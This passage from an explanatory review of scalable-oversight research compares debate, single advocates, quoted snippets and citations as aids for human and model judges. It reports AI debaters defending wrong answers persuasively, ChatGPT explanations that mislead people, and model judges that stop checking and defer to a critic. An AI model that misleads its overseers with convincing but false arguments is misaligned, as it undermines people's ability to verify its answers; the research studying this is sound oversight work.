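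Khan and colleagues also ran a test closer to Parrish and colleagues' question. A GPT-4-Turbo judge read debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater defending a wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both. The pattern was the same with a single advocate.

The two groups' results therefore agree more closely than their titles suggest. In both, snippets from the story helped judges, and adding arguments to the snippets didn't help further. The arguments did more harm in Khan and colleagues' test, perhaps because the judge couldn't check them against the story. But that test used only one model judge, and people may find snippets harder to interpret without explanation. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because they thought human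 readers would find snippets and arguments together more natural.

### When the model chooses which answer to defend

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that comparing debate with a single advocate that is wrong half the time favors debate. Most deployed systems try to give the right answer, so the researchers also looked at cases in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the three tasks where judges couldn't see the article, the model chose correctly 88% of the time.

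Without an opponent, judges were about as likely to accept the model's wrong answers as its right ones. An opponent made them somewhat less likely to accept right answers and much less likely to accept wrong ones. But because most answers were right, overall accuracy on these three tasks was higher without the opponent.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 880 of 1,000 answers are right, and adding an opponent lowers the share of right answers the judge accepts from 95% to 88% and the share of wrong answers it accepts from 80% to 40%.

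| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate | 836 | 96 | 86.0% | 89.7% |
| With an opponent | 774 | 48 | 84.6% | 94.2% |

With an opponent, the judge accepts half as many wrong answers but rejects 62 more right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and accepting wrong answers is especially harmful if developers train a model on the verdicts.

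The benefit also depends on the judge. Kenton and colleagues' debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their weakest judge was Gemma 7B, a much less capable model. On the tasks with a hidden article, Gemma was no more accurate after a debate than with no help. All the judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

### Does the benefit come from rebuttal?

An opponent can supply its own evidence and respond to the other side. Most of the results suggest that the evidence mattered more than the responses. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate when debates went on longer. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change the judges' accuracy.

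A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. A judge hears a case for only one answer from a single advocate, but a case for each answer in a debate. In the signal-detection model described earlier, a judge who is right 78% of the time after seeing one case would be right at least 86% of the time after seeing two equally informative ones, even if neither side replied to the other. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were right 88% of the time. For Michael and colleagues' human debates, the same calculation gives at least 82%, and the observed accuracy was 84%.

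For Khan and colleagues' model judge, the calculation gives a minimum accuracy of 56%, far below the actual 76%. This minimum may be much too low if the judge tended to accept whatever a single advocate said, because its 54% accuracy would then understate its ability. The calculation also assumes that each debater made as strong a case as the single advocate, even though each debater had only half as many words. It shows that a large advantage over a single advocate can arise without rebuttal, but it doesn't prove that rebuttal is useless.

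Differences in time and access to the source may explain why Parrish and colleagues found so little benefit from arguments. Their first judges had only 90 seconds, but the second group still did no better with five minutes and a chance to read replies. Both groups, unlike the judges in the later experiments, could look up a snippet's context in the story, which left less for an opponent to point out.

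The later experiments show that judges do better with evidence from two opposed selectors than from one who is often wrong, and usually better than with no evidence. They don't test whether a neutral reader or an ordinary search could have chosen equally useful quotations within the same budget, which is one of the most useful comparisons. Perez and colleagues made that comparison, with short passages and one sentence per answer, and found no clear advantage for opposed selectors.

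### What newer models might change

The debaters in these experiments were either people or models from 2024 or earlier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, still relies on the studies by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues for the finding that judges do better with debate than with a single advocate who is wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment used a much newer debater, but it hid nothing from the judges, so it doesn't show how well newer models choose quotations for someone who can't see the source.

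Newer models would probably miss fewer decisive passages, the most common failure in Khan and colleagues' debates, but they would also be better at finding misleading quotations for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that the honest side gains more when both sides improve. However, their debaters covered a limited range of ability and argued about short stories, and apparent support for a wrong answer is easier to find in much larger sources.

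## How human and model judges differ in checking

Good snippets help only if the judge checks the answer against them. A judge who instead takes the answer, or an argument for it, on trust is deferring. Both kinds of judge can reach the same verdict, and both will usually be right when the answering system is usually right.

### How a study can tell checking from deferring

A judge who always defers accepts every answer, so the judge's accuracy equals the share of answers that are right. If that share is high, readers of a study that reports only accuracy could mistake deference for skill.

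Researchers can avoid the mistake by reporting verdicts on right and wrong answers separately, and by comparing the judge's accuracy with the accuracy of accepting every answer. They can also keep the answer fixed and change the evidence. A judge who checks should accept the answer less often when the evidence is irrelevant, while a judge who defers will accept it just as often. Menick and colleagues' raters rejected almost all the correct answers shown with random sentences, so they were clearly responding to the evidence, though their instructions had told them to look for support.

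### When explanations are convincingly wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to decide whether claims were true. Half the claims were false. Other people had written them from Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to verify. Some workers read ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search method. Others read a short explanation in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave its verdict, based on the same paragraphs. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims.

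| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's cases for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

There were only two possible verdicts, so anyone who was wrong on a claim that ChatGPT also got wrong had agreed with it. People who read the explanation therefore accepted 87% of ChatGPT's right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a gap of 22 percentage points. People who read only the paragraphs never saw ChatGPT's verdict, but they reached the same one on 79% of the claims it had right and 46% of those it had wrong. Their gap was 33 points, so they were better at telling the claims ChatGPT had right from those it had wrong.

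This difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which was 74% with explanations and 73% with paragraphs. People took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with paragraphs. Someone who copied ChatGPT every time would have scored 78%. If the rates in the table stayed the same, explanations would give higher accuracy than paragraphs only when the model was right on more than about 70% of claims. With a model that was right half the time, people would score 61% with explanations and about 67% with paragraphs.

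People who accepted wrong explanations often said that the explanations were convincing, especially those with quotations, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had mostly noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. Such contradictions may become rarer, since Wen and colleagues found that training on human verdicts made a model's arguments more consistent.

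Showing people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim made them defer to it less, but they did worse where its single explanation would have been right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT correctly placed him fifth when arguing against the claim but repeated that he was third when arguing for it, and some people believed the argument for it. Without the paragraphs, they could not look up the ranking. Adding the paragraphs to the single explanation did not clearly help people catch ChatGPT's errors. With 16 people in each group, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

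### Citations that people rarely open

An explanation gives the judge an argument to examine, but a numbered citation may only suggest that evidence exists. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, these were web pages that a search had found for that answer, and for others they were random pages from earlier participants' questions.

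People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations had no clear advantage over one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see a web address.

Participants who didn't check the citations saw the same citation numbers whether the sources were relevant or random. The lower trust in answers with random citations must therefore come from the few people who checked, from doubts they carried over to later answers, or from chance differences between the groups. When people checked random citations, they gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Trust was also generally lower when people checked citations, but they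 may have checked because they already had doubts.

The experiment measured trust rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Trusting a cited answer more may be reasonable if cited answers are usually better. Each person gave about ten of the 3,040 ratings, but the comparison between zero, one and five citations treats them all as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

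### Research that confirms a wrong answer

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. This seemed to show that ordinary people can get reliable help from an unreliable model by questioning it. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a simpler explanation for part of the result.

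On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and people who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered for themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 55. A model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the model on the other 60, the combined score is 40 + 42 = 82, higher than either gets alone. But the person has accepted all 18 of the model's wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions. If the questions were so hard that the person knew none of the answers, the combined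 score would be the same as the model's.

The number of messages doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. The strategy also can't explain the results on QuALITY, where people had five minutes with a long story they didn't already know. Conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy there.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first gave an estimate, then saw an answer from GPT-4. They knew that its answers were usually but not always right; its actual accuracy was 75%. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look into.

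Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. After up to 16 hours of research each, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research, even when the answers were wrong. It rose more when the answers were right, so the research helped participants somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to offset their general shift towards agreement.

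Many participants took finding no contrary evidence as confirmation. One, who was wrong, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." That inference is sound only if the search would probably have found such reasoning had it existed. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

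Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. If people were well calibrated, research would on average lower their confidence in wrong answers. But some of the rise could be a correction, if participants had trusted GPT-4 too little when they first saw its answers. All participants saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it.

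In most experiments with a single advocate, the advocate is wrong half the time, so judges have no reason to defer to it. Recchia and colleagues point out that these experiments leave out the practical danger that people may trust a real system because it is usually right.

### Ten models with the same evidence

Holding the evidence fixed is easier with model judges. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same passages for each of 293 claims drawn from three datasets. FEVER consists of claims based on Wikipedia, FEVER 2.0 adds claims written to fool fact-checkers, and AVeriTeC has real-world claims. Of the 293 claims, 215 had a settled label of "supported" or "refuted". The last column shows how many of these received a verdict of "not enough information".

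| Judge | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Abstentions on 215 settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.0% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 17 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.0% | 78.5% | 68.0% | 37 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 84.0% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0% | 79.6% | 60.0% | 50 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80.0% | 62.4% | 64.0% | 44 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0% | 60.2% | 53.0% | 82 |
| Phi-4 14B | 80.0% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 60 |
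| gpt-oss 20B | 85.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% | 43 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.0% | 72.0% | 54.0% | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.0% | 73.1% | 48.0% | 40 |

No judge was best on all three datasets. The largest Qwen model, with 122 billion parameters, was the best of its family on FEVER but the worst on AVeriTeC, where the smallest did best. With about 100 claims in each dataset, differences of four to six points could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also used these claims while developing their system, and the small Qwen model was the judge in their main experiments, so the set-up may have suited it. The results don't support choosing a judge by size alone, but they don't show that small judges are better either.

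Every judge abstained on some settled claims. Of the 476 abstentions, 391 were the judges' own verdicts, and automatic checks imposed the other 85. Twenty-six claims drew abstentions from at least seven of the ten judges, and 76 drew none. The researchers did not check whether each set of passages contained the decisive evidence, so some of these abstentions may have been correct.

A judge may also abstain rarely because it is too ready to decide. When Pavlíček and colleagues had the small Qwen model judge claims using passages from all of Wikipedia instead of a small selection, it correctly abstained on only 6 of the 34 FEVER claims labelled as lacking evidence, down from 24. It now had passages about the right subject and usually gave a firm verdict. A few of those verdicts may be defensible if the search found evidence the annotators missed.

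Judges sometimes read the evidence correctly but still gave the wrong verdict. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The small Qwen model found the sentence saying that the holiday does this and wrote that the claim was refuted, but then gave its verdict as "supported". Automatic checks caught 27 similar contradictions across eight of the ten judges. In 19 of them, the judge's reading of the passages pointed to the correct label.

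The same checks left Muse Glimmer with 15 fewer correct verdicts and the small Qwen model with four more. Most of Muse Glimmer's losses occurred because it had marked the evidence as covering too little of the claim. A developer who replaces one judge with another therefore needs to test the surrounding software again.

### What the judge already knows

Khan and colleagues' judges had never seen the story, but judges of real questions usually know something about the subject. If a judge already thinks an answer is 90% likely to be wrong, a snippet with a likelihood ratio of 3 in the answer's favour raises the probability that the answer is right from 10% to only 25%. The judge's earlier belief therefore protects it from a misleading snippet, but leads it to reject a right answer if that belief was mistaken.

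A model that knows a museum's opening rules could reject the claim about free Sundays even though the snippet leaves out the conditions. If the museum changed its rules after the model was trained, its outdated knowledge could make it reject a correct answer backed by a good snippet.

How much a model's knowledge helps depends on the model and the questions. In Si and colleagues' 2023 experiment, ChatGPT's verdicts were right 59.5% of the time without the Wikipedia paragraphs and 78% with them. Carro and colleagues tested newer models on little-known facts about science and technology. Five commercial models picked the correct statement from a pair 85% to 93% of the time before they saw any argument, probably because the facts were in their training data.

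People's knowledge can mislead them in the same way. When participants in Si and colleagues' study rejected a correct explanation, they were most often relying on personal knowledge or a guess. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour.

To see how models handle mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to start from a false general view of the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13% of the time before reading a debate and 8% afterwards. When it started from a true view, its accuracy went from 91% to 93%. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered somewhat better from the false view, rising from 4% to 20%. Carro and colleagues told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, but some may still have been trying to stay in character. A belief given by instruction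 may also affect a model differently from one acquired in training.

A more direct test would be to change a well-known fact in a source and check whether the model's verdict matches the snippet or what the model learned in training. The ability to judge by the snippet alone is useful when the source is more recent than the training data.

### Two debate experiments with nothing hidden

Carro and colleagues' October 2026 study and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, both examine whether opposing arguments help a judge, but neither tests selected snippets. In the October study, debaters made claims about science and technology without quoting from a fixed source. In the May study, the judge saw the entire problem and proposed solution. The results can show how a judge treats an argument, but not whether the judge would notice what a selector has left out.

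#### People who changed their minds

Human judges in the October study chose between two statements, read one debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate instead of a debate, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Most model judges did not improve significantly, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

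People improved more than the models, but their final accuracy wasn't clearly above chance. The 92 people started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing and ended at 57.6%, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The models improved less partly because they had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 was right 90% of the time after the debates.

Model judges could also defer to one another. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong. The opposite was true in panels of different models, but these panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

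#### Judges who stopped checking

In the May study, one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and then argued for its solution. In the debate version, another copy of the same model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro F1 score, and how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

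| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score with critic | Judge did its own checking: no critic | Judge did its own checking: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7 to +14 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +16 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0 | 67% | 53% |

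The critic helped in three of the five pairings, cutting the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated its comments as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's comments.

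The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts that it had worked out for itself fell by 51 points, but its score hardly changed. Deferring to the critic did little harm because the critic was about as accurate as the judge. A developer who looked only at the score would not have known that the judge had largely stopped checking, and might have found out only when a less accurate critic misled it.

In the successful pairings, we can't tell from the scores whether the judge checked the critic's work or deferred to it either, because the judge scored within three points of the critic, as it would have by copying. The evidence that it checked comes from a review of transcripts. For the programming problems, that review covered only a sample. We also can't tell from the study whether a better critic or a more careful judge matters more, because the two always occurred together in its five pairings.

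A second opinion can make a judge less careful, which is the most relevant finding for selected snippets. A model that receives snippets from two sides might check each one, or it might adopt the conclusion of whichever side sounds more reliable. Researchers could test which it does by showing it a critic who confidently states a wrong conclusion, along with snippets that refute that conclusion.

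### Is a stronger judge a safer one?

There is some evidence that more capable judges check answers better. In the May study, the three pairings that benefited from a critic were the most capable ones. In Wang's training experiments, the judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones were also harder to fool. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge gained nothing from debates about a hidden article. In Mohammadi's pilot study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found unsupported additions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had missed.

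Other results show no such pattern. Qwen's largest model had no consistent advantage over the smaller ones when given identical evidence. Xu's newer judges, tested individually, gave firm verdicts on conflicting evidence at least as often as the older panel of three. Carro and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after hearing a single advocate, although it was initially far more accurate than the human judges.

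These findings are compatible because a stronger model can make different mistakes from a weaker one. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, Joren and colleagues found that small models abstain or make errors even when the evidence is sufficient, while large models tend to answer even when it isn't. Suppose a small judge accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while a large judge accepts 90% and 20%. The large judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 85% against 80%, but it accepts twice as many wrong answers, so it would be the worse choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid them.

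A stronger judge also can't make up for evidence it never receives, unless it has some knowledge of its own. In the example of a source with 20 sentences, even a judge who reasoned perfectly was wrong almost half the time after seeing one sentence chosen to favour the answer.
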